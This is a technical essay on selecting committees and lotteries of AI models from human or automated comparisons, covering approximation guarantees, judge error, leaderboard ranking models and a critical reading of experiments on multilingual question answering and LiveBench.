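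To see why the game works, let θ* be the winning value of the best committee of size k. This committee has a weighted ordinal coverage of at least θ* under any weights, so greedy selection always finds a committee whose weighted coverage is at least 63% of θ*, minus a small error. No rival can do much better against the committees than the weighted average of rivals for long, because a rival that keeps winning gains weight until it makes up most of that average. By the standard analysis, any rival's advantage over the weighted average across R rounds is at most about √(2 ln m/R), which is of order ε when R is of order ln m/ε².

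*Robust Optimization for Non-Convex Objectives* (Chen, Lucier and colleagues, 2017) analyses a more general form of this game. It shows how to use any method that finds a good solution for a known mixture of goals to build a lottery over solutions that does well on every goal. Here, the goals are the win rates against the different rivals.

The game can require many comparisons if the insurer requests new ones in every round. Its audits alone take roughly 1/(kε²) times as many comparisons as sorting everything once, ignoring constants and minor logarithmic terms. For three members and ε = 0.1, that is 33 times as many. It is better to sort the candidates once on a sample of tasks, store the rankings, and run the game on them without new comparisons. A sample large enough to estimate θ for every committee is also large enough for this. The game then reduces computing time rather than the number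 of comparisons, which is useful when there are too many committees to check one by one.

### What the game delivers

Neoh and colleagues prove two results about the R committees. The first is about a *lottery* that picks one of them, each with equal probability. The lottery's average win rate against any rival is at least 63% of θ*, minus ε, where a committee that includes the rival counts as winning. The insurer could use the lottery by drawing a trio for each new letter. It would still run only three models per letter, but it would have to maintain every model that appears in any of the trios.

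A lottery can do better than any single committee. In the four-model example, no pair has a θ above 0.8, but a lottery that picks A and D three quarters of the time, and A and B otherwise, does at least as well as each rival on at least 85% of letters. Including A and B helps because that committee always beats C, although it loses to D on 60% of letters. The guarantee is an average over draws and doesn't cover the particular committee drawn. An insurer that drew once and kept the result would have a one-in-four chance of being left with A and B.

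The 63% guarantee is also weak for a lottery. Suppose the rival and three members are four independent draws from the same weights. By symmetry, the rival ranks strictly above all three members at most a quarter of the time. Picking members at random from the current weights therefore covers at least 75% of pairs on average, without any comparisons. Greedy selection guarantees only 70% of the best possible coverage for a committee of three. Charikar and colleagues use the symmetry argument to show that every pool has a lottery over committees of size k that no rival beats on more than 1/(k + 1) of tasks on average. Earlier, *Group Fairness in Committee Selection* (2019) showed how to approximate such lotteries in polynomial time using multiplicative weights.

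An insurer that wanted only a worst-case guarantee could thus replace greedy selection in step 2 with random draws. Greedy selection is still useful because it often does much better than its guaranteed minimum, and it can take advantage of a pool in which some trio beats nearly every alternative.

The second result avoids randomness by combining all R committees into one. Since adding members never lowers a win rate, this union has a θ of at least 63% of θ*, minus ε. But it can have up to kR members. For the pairwise experiment by Neoh and colleagues, which had 37 candidates, take k = 3 and ε = 0.1. Then

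R ≈ ln 37 / 0.1² ≈ 361, and kR ≈ 1,083.

The limit on the size of the union is 29 times the size of the pool, so it permits choosing all 37 models. The guarantee then holds trivially, because no rival is left outside and θ is 1 by convention. This calculation is generous because it sets the constant in front of ln m/ε² to 1. The proof keeps the rivals' advantage below ε/4, which takes about 11,600 rounds by the standard bound. Even with the constant at 1, the limit would exclude models only in pools of more than about 2,300.

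The union may be much smaller in practice, because the same models can appear in many of the committees, but this isn't guaranteed. Charikar and colleagues show, using the formula in the proof that five candidates suffice, that every pool has a committee of eleven with a θ of at least 0.71. That is higher than the θ greedy selection guarantees for the union of trios, even if the best trio beats every rival on every task. However, the formula doesn't provide an efficient way to find the eleven.

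### Why there is no guarantee for one small committee

Neither result gives the insurer the single trio it originally wanted, one whose θ is at least some fixed fraction of the best. Any one trio in the lottery may lose badly to some rival, and the union, though a single committee, may be far too large.

More general problems of this kind are computationally hard. Chen and colleagues show that it is NP-hard to find a set of limited size whose worst result on any goal is at least 63% of the best possible, even when each goal just adds up the values of the set's members. *Efficient algorithms for robust submodular maximization under matroid constraints* (2018) cites a stronger result by Krause and colleagues, that with arbitrarily many goals, it is NP-hard to guarantee even an approximation factor that grows polynomially. Researchers in this area therefore often allow larger sets.

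These results leave the question open for θ because they allow the goals to be unrelated, whereas the win rates against different rivals all come from the same rankings. The polynomial-time algorithm for complete rankings can get as close to the best θ as desired, but it is impractically slow. The remaining gap is a fast method that uses fewer comparisons than full sorting when the pool is easy and guarantees a fixed fraction of the best θ for one committee of size k. Neoh and colleagues neither provide such a method nor prove that it is impossible.

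The insurer can still take the committee with the highest audited θ from the R rounds. Some evidence from another problem suggests that this is reasonable. Chen and colleagues used their game to choose ten starting points for spreading influence through a network of 7,115 Wikipedia users, with ten possible versions of the network. The lottery did better in the worst version than three simpler methods, and the individual sets from each round also did well. An audit on fresh tasks can establish how good the chosen committee is, but the committee is not guaranteed to be close to the best.

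## Judges who err and judges who disagree

The guarantees so far assume that every answer is fixed and correct, but real judges make errors and disagree with each other. A claims handler makes an error if they misread a policy and approve a summary with the wrong payout. Two managers may disagree without either being wrong if they read the same pair of letters carefully and prefer different ones because one values warmth and the other brevity. Collecting more answers can average out errors, but it only gives a more precise measure of a disagreement and doesn't remove it.

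### When judges make mistakes

Random mistakes add noise to the results, and they also favor redundant committees over complementary ones. Suppose handlers have a 10% chance of answering each yes/no question wrongly, independently of the others. In one committee, all three models solve the same 70% of claims. In another, each model solves a different 25%, so the committee covers 75%. If the insurer counts a claim as covered whenever it has recorded at least one yes, the first committee appears to cover 78.1% of claims and the second only 75.7%. The insurer will miss a claim that all three models solve only if all three answers are wrong, but a single wrong answer can make it miss a claim that only one model solves.

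The simplest remedy is to ask each question several times and take the majority answer. Teh and Goldberg (2026), in *Learning Lotteries with Minimal Stakeholder Violations from Membership Queries*, calculate how many repeats this takes. If each answer is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, then for a method that asks Q questions,

r = 2 ln(Q/δ) / (1 − 2p)²

repeats of each question make every majority correct with probability at least 1 − δ. Full questioning of the insurer's forty candidates took 412,000 judgments. With a 10% error rate and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 50 repeats, which would turn seven years of one handler's work into 350.

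But the insurer only needs accurate estimates of coverage, which it can get without correcting every answer. If it knows that the error rate is 10%, it can score each recorded no as 1.125 and each recorded yes as −0.125. The score then averages exactly 1 when a model has really failed and 0 when it has really succeeded. Multiplying the three members' scores on each claim, then averaging over claims, gives an unbiased estimate of the trio's miss rate. The products span a wider range than plain yes/no answers, so by Hoeffding's inequality the insurer needs about two and a half times as many claims. That still takes far fewer judgments than 50 repeats. To learn the error rate, the insurer could have a panel of experts recheck a few hundred answers.

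Errors especially harm failure-conditioned greedy selection, which compares candidates only on tasks that the committee misses. Suppose the first member solves 90% of claims. Handlers record true failures on 9% of claims and false failures on another 9%, so the committee already handles half of the claims recorded as failures. A second handler can check each recorded failure before anyone judges the other candidates on that claim. If the insurer keeps only the claims on which both handlers record a failure, 90% of the remaining failures are real. The check adds one judgment per recorded failure, while comparing the remaining candidates on a claim can take dozens.

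Uncorrected errors may do only moderate damage in practice. *Diverse Committees with Incomplete or Inaccurate Approval Ballots* tested this on 18 discussions from Polis, a platform where people vote on one another's statements, and on 100 synthetic elections. The researchers made 10% of the votes wrong and then chose a committee of eight statements each time. The committees still had 95% to 97% of the coverage they had with correct votes, although for one discussion the theoretical guarantee would have required repeating every question 32 times. When each voter also saw only about 20 statements, the figure fell to between 70% and 80%. With about 100 statements per voter, it was between 85% and 95%. The synthetic elections were an easy test, since choosing the eight most popular statements came within about 1.3% of the best method's coverage.

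All these remedies rely on errors being independent. A handler who misunderstands an exclusion clause will give the same wrong answer fifty times, and Teh and Goldberg note that persistent errors of this kind need a different model. Asking other handlers helps only if they don't share the misunderstanding. The lawyers who assessed AI-written documents in *JudgmentBench* tended to prefer longer ones, and a majority vote among them would have kept that bias.

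### What agreement rates can and cannot show

Judges usually agree more when they compare than when they rate, partly because people use rating scales differently. In Zhao and colleagues' study of Chinese paintings, one expert's average score was 2.30 out of 5 and another's was 3.65. The share of paintings that an expert scored 1 or 5 ranged from 10% to 81%. Comparisons remove these differences, because a strict judge and a generous one can still put two paintings in the same order. The correlation between each expert's ranking and the group's ranged from 0.777 to 0.923 when the experts compared paintings, and from 0.714 to 0.870 when they rated them.

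Direct scoring and pairwise comparison often give similar results. For one collection of texts, *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.85 between experts' direct scores and scores calculated from people's pairwise comparisons.

On matters of taste, agreement can be low even for comparisons. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people judged which of two arguments was more persuasive, and pairs of judges agreed only 56.0% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.118.

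Two different situations could produce an agreement rate of 56%. In the first, one argument in each pair really is more persuasive, and each person independently picks the wrong one a third of the time. Two people then agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability (2/3)² + (1/3)², or about 56%. In the second, nobody makes mistakes, but a third of people have different tastes from the rest on each pair, and the same calculation applies. The insurer can tell the two apart by asking the same people again after they have forgotten their first answers. They would contradict themselves 44% of the time in the first case and never in the second.

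The model that Neoh and colleagues use can accommodate disagreement between readers, because the insurer can treat each combination of a letter and a reader as one task with its own ranking of the candidates. A good committee then includes, for most readers, a candidate that suits them. But the methods for choosing a committee store each task and use it for several questions, so the same reader has to answer all of them. If every reader answers only once, even an unlimited number of readers may not be enough.

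### Two populations with identical totals

*Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) shows this with six models and two populations of users. Each string of letters below ranks the models from best to worst.

| Population | Share of users | Rankings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | ABCDEF |
| 1 | 40% | FEDCBA |
| 2 | 10% each | ABCFDE, CBDFEA, CDAFBE, AEBFDC, BEDFAC, ADEFCB, ADEFBC, BCEFAD, BCEFDA, ACDFEB |

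In both populations, exactly 60% of users prefer the alphabetically earlier model in each of the fifteen pairs. Any method that uses only these totals has to treat the populations alike, and the natural top three is A, B and C. This trio includes every user's favourite in population 2, but in population 1 it gives 40% of users the three models they like least.

The winning value θ is a committee's win rate against its strongest outside rival. For the trio A, B and C, it is 1 in population 2 but only 0.6 in population 1. A committee must include A and F to reach 1 in population 1, and A, B and C to reach 1 in population 2. No trio can include all four models, so pooled comparisons cannot identify the best committee, however many people take part.

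Two answers from each user are enough to tell these populations apart. If the insurer asks each user to compare F with A and F with B, 40% of users in population 1 choose F both times. In population 2 nobody does, although F wins 40% of its comparisons with A and 40% with B in both populations.

Larger committees can require more answers from each person. Haghtalab and colleagues use an earlier construction with k + 1 models and k + 1 populations of users. Someone who learns each user's ranking of only k of the models cannot tell the populations apart. Yet in each population a different model is the favourite of more than 1/(k + 1) of users, and the worst committee of k models is the one that omits it. Even a complete ranking of k models from each person can therefore fail to show which model is most important to include.

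### The Bradley–Terry model

Public leaderboards mostly work from pooled comparisons. On LMArena, the best-known one, a user enters a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one. The site turns these votes into a ranking with the *Bradley–Terry model*, which gives each AI model i a single score sᵢ and assumes that

probability that i beats j = 1 / (1 + e^(−(sᵢ − sⱼ))).

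The site chooses the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. Two models with equal scores each win half the time, and a model with a 1-point lead wins 73% of the time. This works well if all users share roughly one ranking and their votes reflect it with some random error. The formula does not include who is voting or what the prompt was, so it treats disagreement as error. It also cannot represent a cycle, such as the one between the three letter-writing models.

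The ranking can also depend on which other models are in the pool. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, point out that a model can beat every other model head to head and still not come first, and that adding near copies of a model can change the order. For example, suppose 60% of users rank three models A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others 60% of the time. But when every pair has equally many votes, the Bradley–Terry ranking orders models by their total wins. A wins 60% of its comparisons overall, while B wins 70% because it always beats C, so B comes first. Without C, A would come first. If C is the same model as B with a slightly worse prompt, then adding it has moved B to the top.

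### Leaving no large group out

Haghtalab and colleagues propose a different standard, *local stability*, for pools with real disagreement. A committee of k models is locally stable if, for every outside model, at most 1/k of users prefer it to every committee member. The idea is that no group large enough to deserve one of the k places should prefer the same outside model to the whole committee. In population 1, the committee of A, B and C fails this test, because 40% of users prefer F to all three and the limit is a third.

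The *stability ratio* measures how close a committee of k members is to being locally stable. It is k times the largest share of users who prefer any one outsider to every member, or k(1 − θ), and the committee is locally stable if the ratio is at most 1. For A, B and C in population 1, the ratio is 1.2. For committees of three or more, local stability is a stricter condition than being a Condorcet winning set, and in some of the pools built from nested cycles, no committee of three is locally stable.

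Haghtalab and colleagues adapt a method by Jiang, Munagala and Wang to find a committee with a low ratio. The original method fills about half of the places, then half of the rest for people whom the first members serve badly, and so on. It requires complete rankings. The new version repeats these steps until all the places are full, using samples of users who each answer a limited number of comparisons.

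1. Calculate a lottery over committees of the size needed for this round, such that no single model often beats a committee drawn from it. This uses multiplicative weights and comparisons from a sample of users.
2. For each committee in the lottery, estimate how many users it satisfies. A committee satisfies a user if its best member is at least as good, for that user, as the best member of a random committee from the lottery at least about a quarter of the time.
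3. Add the committee that leaves the fewest users unsatisfied. At most about a quarter remain.
4. Draw new users for the next round, and keep only those whom no round so far has satisfied.

Doing step 2 exactly would require a user's full ranking. The method instead approximates it by drawing a few committees from the lottery and having the user compare their best members, which takes a number of comparisons roughly proportional to the committee's size. The committees halve in size each round, so each user makes on the order of k comparisons in total, ignoring logarithmic factors and the required accuracy. The reduction in comparisons relative to a full ranking is greatest when a small committee is chosen from a large pool.

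The guarantee is weak for committees of realistic size. With perfect estimates, the share of users who prefer the same outsider to every committee member is limited to 16/k, where k is the number of members, as in the original method. For sixteen members or fewer, this limit is at least 100%, so it rules nothing out. For twenty members, it is still 80%. Estimation errors raise the 16 in this limit to about 19 if each estimate is within 0.01 of the true value, and to 39 if each is within 0.05. Reducing the error from 0.05 to 0.01 takes about 25 times as many comparisons per user.

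The measured results are much better than the bound of 16/k. In their first experiment, Haghtalab and colleagues simulated users who cluster around k different rankings of twenty candidates, with varying amounts of random deviation. The method's committees generally had stability ratios below 1, while the top k of a Bradley–Terry ranking often had higher ratios. For a committee of five, a ratio below 1 means that fewer than 20% of users prefer any one outsider, whereas the bound allows all users to. In one run for a committee of five, the method sampled 18,540 simulated users, who made a median of 38 comparisons each and a maximum of 98.

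The second experiment used LMArena votes to make the simulation more realistic. The researchers took the twenty highest-ranked models and the twenty largest categories of prompt, and fitted a separate ranking for each category. They then simulated users whose preferences varied around these rankings, dividing the users among categories in proportion to the votes. When users deviated little from their category's ranking, the top four and the top five of the overall Bradley–Terry ranking were both unstable. When users deviated moderately, only the top five was unstable. Lack of data can't explain this, since the Bradley–Terry ranking used all 190 comparisons from each of 100,000 simulated users.

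The researchers' own two rankings were stable at every length. They built the first by choosing committees of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and listing the members in that order. This method has a proven factor of 64, four times that for a single committee. The second method adds one model per round and has no strong guarantee, but it did slightly better. In one run it sampled 74,150 users with a median of only five comparisons each, compared with 39,080 users and a median of 24 for the first method. Real users may not behave like the simulated ones, because the simulation assumes that each person has one fixed ranking, and a real user may prefer one model for code and another for poetry.

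### Why one comparison per person is not enough for averages either

An organisation might care more about users' average satisfaction than about leaving groups out. This goal is different because a minority's strong preference can outweigh a majority's weak one. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) prove in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that pooled comparisons fail here too. In their model, each user assigns every option a utility between 0 and 1. The chance that a user chooses one option over another follows the Bradley–Terry formula, with the user's utilities multiplied by a constant β (beta) in place of the scores. Users therefore often choose the option they value less when their preference is weak, but rarely when it is strong.

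Suppose that, in comparisons of A with B, three quarters of users choose A 70% of the time and the other quarter choose A 2% of the time. A wins 53% of all votes. With β = 5, the formula implies that A's utility is 0.17 higher than B's for the first group and 0.78 lower for the second. Averaged over all users, B's utility is 0.07 higher. In another population, every user chooses A 53% of the time, so A is slightly better for everyone. If each user votes only once, both populations produce the same data, with 53% of votes for A.

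The formula is curved, so an average of probabilities doesn't determine the average utility. Raising the chance of choosing A from 50% to 70% takes a much smaller change in utility than lowering it from 22% to 2%. Gölz and colleagues show that with one comparison per user, any method can choose an option far worse than the best. For β = 5, the best option's average utility can be about 2.5 times that of the chosen option, and this factor grows in proportion to β when β is large.

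*How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) studies how many times each person would have to make the same comparison on the same task. The answer depends on the *gap*, the smallest difference in average utility between any two models. Suppose a person compares two models d times and the first model wins W times. The naive method calculates the difference in utility that best explains W, limits it to the possible range of −1 to 1, and averages over people. This limit biases the average. If the true difference is 1, chance can lower an estimate but not raise it, so the average is too low by an amount of order 1/√d. The naive method can therefore need on the order of 1/gap² repeats per person and task.

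A better method replaces each estimate by

(H_W − H_(d−W)) / β,

where H_n = 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/n and H₀ = 0. If p is the user's chance of choosing the first model, the expected value of this expression is

(1/β) × Σ (pᵏ − (1 − p)ᵏ)/k, summed over k from 1 to d.

With infinitely many terms, the sum would equal the difference in utility. The missing terms shrink exponentially as d grows, so on the order of log(1/gap) repeats are enough. In the example with A and B, each user must make at least eight comparisons for this method to put B ahead, even with unlimited users.

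No method can improve on log(1/gap) in general. The probability of any particular sequence of d answers is a polynomial in p of degree at most d. Aiyer and Shao construct two populations in which p, p² and so on up to pᵈ have the same averages, so any sequence of d answers from one person has the same probability in both. The difference in utility is not a polynomial in p, and its average can be positive in one population and negative in the other.

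The saving applies only to the number of repeats. Each model still needs on the order of 1/gap² combinations of a person and a task. But not everyone has to do the maximum number of repeats. One of Aiyer and Shao's methods draws a random number of repeats for each person and gives more weight to the rarer long sequences. In an experiment with simulated users, it used between 1 and 2.24 comparisons on average, even as the gap fell from 0.06 to 0.002.

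Existing data fall short of these requirements. An early LMArena dataset, from January 2024, had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. The site also often changes the pair of models when a user enters a new prompt, so even these few votes rarely repeat a comparison. Repeats could be collected deliberately, but the statistical model requires a person's repeated answers to be independent, and a manager who sees the same two letters again will probably remember her choice. The insurer would need new letters from the same two models for the same kind of claim. Repeats also measure the strength of a preference only if people with weak preferences are less consistent. If managers always gave the same answer, as in the model of Neoh and colleagues, repeats would not measure it.

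To choose a good committee, we should therefore ask each person to compare many different models, but to find the best average, we have to ask some people to compare the same two models several times.

Asking the same person different questions can also help when choosing a single model. Ebadian, Halpern and Micha, in *Metric Distortion with Elicited Pairwise Comparisons*, treat people and candidates as points in a space where everyone prefers nearer candidates. With m candidates and t comparisons per person, every method will in some cases choose a candidate whose average distance from people is at least m/t − 1 times the smallest possible. For forty candidates, this is 39 times with one comparison per person and 3 times with ten. With one comparison each, there is always some candidate that at most 5% of people have compared with anything, and the rest may all love it or all hate it. They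 also give a method that matches this limit up to a constant factor and never has to return to an earlier person. It uses earlier answers to choose later questions. If the organisation fixes all questions in advance, the worst-case ratio grows to the order of m²/t.

### Drawing a model at random

A committee responds to disagreement by offering several outputs. If an organisation can run only one model per request, it can instead draw that model from a lottery. Choo, Goldberg and Teh (2026), in *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, look for a lottery that every stakeholder accepts. Each stakeholder has a private score for every option and accepts a lottery if its average score reaches a private minimum. Their example has three options and three stakeholders:

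| Stakeholder | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Minimum | Lottery (25%, 60%, 15%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.725 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.32 |

No single option is acceptable to all three stakeholders, but all three accept the lottery in the last column. The organisation doesn't see these numbers. It can only propose a lottery to a stakeholder and hear yes or no.

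To learn one stakeholder's requirement, the method first queries the stakeholder about each option alone. It then mixes an accepted option with a rejected one and repeatedly halves the range of proportions to find the tipping point, where the stakeholder's answer changes. Stakeholder 1, for example, accepts option 1, rejects option 3, and accepts mixtures of the two that contain at least 50% of option 1. Because average scores are linear in the probabilities, m − 1 such tipping points determine the whole requirement.

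The organisation doesn't have to learn everyone's requirement. It proposes a lottery, learns the requirement of someone who rejects it, calculates a new lottery that meets every requirement learned so far, and repeats. Either everyone eventually accepts, or the known requirements contradict one another. A contradiction proves that no acceptable lottery exists, so the organisation can stop searching and develop better options.

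Teh and Goldberg deal with this second case. In their example, a strict chatbot gives harmful replies to 0.2% of risky prompts and refuses 12% of harmless requests, while a lenient one has rates of 1% and 2%. Sending two thirds of conversations to the strict version gives about 0.47% and 8.7%, which satisfies a safety team's limit of 0.5% and a hospital's limit of 9%. If a regulator then demands at most 0.3% harmful replies, the strict version must handle at least 87.5% of conversations, but the hospital accepts at most 70%. No split satisfies both, so the aim becomes minimizing the number of stakeholders who reject the lottery.

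With many stakeholders, asking a random sample is enough. For a fixed number of options, the sample size needed depends on the tolerated error, measured as a share of all stakeholders, and not on the number of stakeholders. In simulations with 500 stakeholders and three options, a random sample of 120 led on average to fewer than ten more rejections than the best lottery. A developer that always consults the same stakeholders has no such assurance. Teh and Goldberg prove that with three or more options, any method without randomness will, in the worst case, choose a lottery that is rejected by everyone who wasn't asked, even though another lottery would satisfy everybody.

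*Maximal lotteries* need only comparisons. A maximal lottery draws a model at random, with probabilities set so that the drawn model beats any fixed rival at least half the time on average, counting a draw of the rival itself as half a win. Such a lottery always exists, even when majorities form a cycle. For the three letter-writing models, it draws each with probability one third. If a single model beats every other, the lottery always chooses that model. Adding exact copies of a model only splits that model's probability among the copies. Gölz and colleagues also show that, with one comparison per user, maximal lotteries have the smallest possible worst-case loss of average utility. For large β, the Bradley–Terry ranking's worst case is at least about twice as bad.

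But a maximal lottery still depends only on pooled totals. In both populations of the six-model example, it always chooses A, which 40% of population 1 like least. Khalaf and colleagues found that it can also change abruptly when the mix of users changes. In their example, English-speaking users prefer model 1 to models 2 and 3. Spanish-speaking users have a cycle in which 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3, and 3 beats 1. Every preference in both groups is 80 to 20. If 51% of users speak English, the maximal lottery always draws model 1, although 80% of Spanish speakers prefer model 3 to it. If 49% do, it draws models 1 and 3 almost half the time each.

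Their *robust lottery* maximizes the win rate in the worst-off group instead. On LMArena votes grouped by the language of the prompt, the maximal lottery put all its probability on Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the most robust version spread it over Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Opus 4. On votes the researchers had held back, the most robust version raised the lowest win rate of any group and slightly lowered the highest. The groups matter because two randomly chosen language groups had opposite preferences 42% to 47% of the time on the five most disputed pairs of models. However, the organisation has to know the groups in advance, and grouping votes by language won't reveal a disagreement between people who want short answers and people who want long ones.

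Unlike a committee, a lottery doesn't let anyone choose after seeing the outputs. In population 1, a committee of A and F gives every user their favourite if each user can pick. A lottery that draws A and F equally often gives every user their favourite half the time and their least favourite the other half. Always using A satisfies 60% of users completely and the rest not at all. But the lottery runs one model per request, instead of the committee's two, and needs nobody to pick the better output. A lottery suits requirements about overall rates, such as a limit on harmful replies. It suits the insurer's letters less well, because each claimant receives only one letter.

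## What the experiments on language models show

Neoh and colleagues tested their methods on stored results from real language models, as in the tests of Select-LLM, with one experiment for each kind of feedback. Each result a method looked up counted as one query. Neither experiment involved human judges. They call the study illustrative because they meant it to check the theory's broad predictions, not to compare systems for building ensembles.

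### Question answering in five languages

The yes/no experiment used 1,976 questions in Japanese, Korean, Arabic, Hindi and Thai, each with a short answer in a given passage. The pool of 89 candidates came from five small models, each specialized in one of the languages. Each model had twenty prompts, which combined five ways of framing the answer with four styles of instruction (formal or casual, in English or the local language). A program marked an answer as correct if it matched or contained an accepted one. The researchers chose committees using 1,482 of the questions and tested them on the other 494.

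The table gives each committee's coverage of the test questions. The first four methods had a budget of about a million queries.

| Method | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 | k = 6 | k = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure-conditioned greedy | 0.643 | 0.702 | 0.737 | 0.767 | 0.793 |
| Greedy, equal samples | 0.639 | 0.703 | 0.740 | 0.767 | 0.787 |
| Greedy, bandit rule | 0.638 | 0.694 | 0.734 | 0.761 | 0.783 |
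| Best of some random committees | 0.586 | 0.657 | 0.699 | 0.730 | 0.756 |
| The k most accurate candidates | 0.562 | 0.591 | 0.614 | 0.635 | 0.652 |
| Best possible | 0.688 | 0.761 | 0.800 | 0.830 | 0.854 |

The second method tests every candidate on the same number of questions at each step. The third uses more queries on candidates that look promising or that it has tested little. The fourth draws committees at random, scores each on the training questions, and keeps the best. The researchers found the committees in the last row using the test answers, so no method that uses only training questions could be expected to match them.

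Three candidates chosen for complementarity cover almost as many questions as the seven most accurate ones, because the most accurate candidates tend to get the same questions right. The researchers then removed the five most accurate candidates, which were all the Japanese specialist model with different prompts. Coverage by the top three by accuracy rose from 0.56 to 0.60, since they no longer all came from one model. The best possible coverage stayed the same, because the best committees had not included any of those five. The failure-conditioned method scored about the same as before, with 0.64 for three members and 0.79 for seven.

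The design of this pool favours complementarity, because five specialists in five languages will naturally succeed on different questions. Anyone who knew how the pool was built would include several languages in the committee. The obvious rule is to take the best candidate for each language, but Neoh and colleagues did not test it. Their result is good evidence against choosing from a pool of specialists by overall accuracy, but much weaker evidence about an insurer with forty prompts for general-purpose models, where there may be no such specialisation.

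### Thirty-seven models on LiveBench

The pairwise experiment used published scores from LiveBench, a public benchmark that grades answers automatically. The full table covered 195 models and 494 questions of seven types. The researchers dropped three types that had only two possible scores. They then kept only the models with scores on at least 80% of the questions, and only the questions on which all those models had scores. This left 37 models and 215 questions about word connections, paraphrasing, story writing and putting scrambled plots in order. They used 107 questions to choose committees and 108 to test them.

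A program answered each pairwise query by comparing two models' scores on the same question. Many scores were tied. For three of the four question types, the 37 models fell into three ranks or fewer on the median question. The theory has no ties, but here a committee that tied with a rival counted as doing at least as well. This makes a high winning value θ much easier to reach, because a committee with even one member in the top group on a question can't lose that question to any rival.

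| Method | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 | k = 6 | k = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery from the repeated game | 0.954 | 0.954 | 0.958 | 0.959 | 0.962 |
| Best single committee from the game | 0.954 | 0.954 | 0.956 | 0.959 | 0.967 |
| One greedy pass | – | 0.954 | 0.956 | 0.961 | 0.962 |
| Best of some random committees | 0.943 | 0.950 | 0.953 | 0.953 | 0.957 |
| Top k by average rank | 0.889 | 0.907 | 0.935 | 0.954 | 0.954 |
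| Best possible single committee | 0.954 | 0.972 | 0.981 | 0.991 | 0.991 |

The methods in the first four rows again had about a million queries. One greedy pass for three members never used that many, so its first cell is empty.

The lottery clearly outperformed the top-ranked models for small committees, but its lead almost disappeared at six members. Playing the game for several rounds brought no visible benefit over a single greedy pass. The second row is the most encouraging for an organisation that wants one fixed committee, because the best single committee from the game did as well as the lottery, although the theory offers no guarantee for it. Combining the committees from all rounds raised θ by at most 0.005, despite the extra members.

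Here too the researchers removed the five strongest candidates, this time by average rank. OpenAI's o1-preview was far ahead with an average rank of 1.4, and the next four, including Grok 3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged between 4.4 and 5.4. Removing only one or three would have left others from this leading group in place. Without the five, the lottery's θ rose from 0.914 to 0.964 as the committee grew, but adding more of the top-ranked models soon stopped helping. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the results are of little use for choosing which models to combine now.

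### A million queries to a small table

The yes/no training data contain 89 × 1,482 = 131,898 results. A budget of a million queries is more than seven times that, which is possible only because repeated lookups of the same result count as queries. In practice, an insurer would record each judgment and reuse it.

Reading all 131,898 results in the training table once would probably have given a better committee than the adaptive method, which reached a coverage of 0.643 with a million queries. With larger budgets, the failure-conditioned method levels off at about 0.66 for three members. More queries can only bring its estimates closer to the true rates in the table, so ordinary greedy selection using all the results should also reach roughly 0.66.

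There is some evidence that the failure-conditioned method needs fewer queries at the low end. It overtook the three most accurate candidates somewhere between 30,000 and 100,000 queries, and finding those three takes the full 131,898. But an organisation with the full table could run greedy selection, or have a computer check every trio, instead of picking the top three.

Neoh and colleagues also report a hundredfold reduction in queries compared with the random-committee method, which needed 100 million to reach a coverage of 0.638. That method uses the data very inefficiently. Scoring one trio takes up to 3 × 1,482 = 4,446 queries, and the method starts again for the next trio even if it shares two members with the first. A million queries are enough to score about 225 of the 113,564 trios, or somewhat more if scoring stops at a trio's first success on each question. Reading the table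 once would provide all the data needed to score every trio.

The pairwise budget is even less realistic. Sorting 37 models takes about 144 comparisons per question, or about 15,400 for all 107 training questions. Even comparing every pair on every training question would take only 71,262 comparisons. The plots begin at 100,000, so they can't show any saving over making every comparison once.

The random-committee results also indicate how well full sorting would have done. Scoring a trio takes 107 × 36 = 3,852 comparisons, so scoring all 7,770 trios takes about 30 million. With that many comparisons, the random-committee method had checked practically every trio and reached a θ of 0.952. Anyone with the 15,400 comparisons from sorting could do the same search on a computer and get the same answer. The lottery reached 0.954, which is better by a fifth of one test question, but took about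 65 times as many comparisons as sorting.

Another reason for caution is that the two simpler greedy methods in the first table came within about one percentage point of the failure-conditioned method at every committee size, and the equal-sample version was slightly ahead at four and five members. Neoh and colleagues acknowledge this and say their method's advantage is its guarantee. But the settings they tried included ε = 3, an error larger than the maximum possible coverage. In most of the pairwise runs, each greedy search used ε = 0.35, for which the guaranteed weighted coverage is at most 0.28.

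A fairer test would count each stored result once, even if a method used it repeatedly, and compare the methods at budgets below the size of the table. It would also need a larger pool or more questions, because dropping weak candidates early helps most when judging everything is impractical.

### Which differences are larger than chance

The error bars in the study measure only how much each method's randomness changes its results on the same training and test questions. They don't measure how much the results would vary with different questions, because each experiment used a single random split. Repeating the analysis on new splits would have taken little computing time, since all of it runs in under an hour on one large machine.

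The differences are easier to understand as numbers of test questions. One question corresponds to a difference of 0.002 in the yes/no experiment and 0.009 in the pairwise one.

| Comparison | Lead at k = 3 | Lead at k = 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Failure-conditioned over most accurate | 40 of 494 | 70 of 494 |
| Failure-conditioned over random committees | 28 of 494 | 19 of 494 |
| Failure-conditioned over equal-sample greedy | 2 of 494 | 3 of 494 |
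| Lottery over top k by average rank | 7 of 108 | 1 of 108 |
| Lottery over random committees | 1 of 108 | 1 of 108 |

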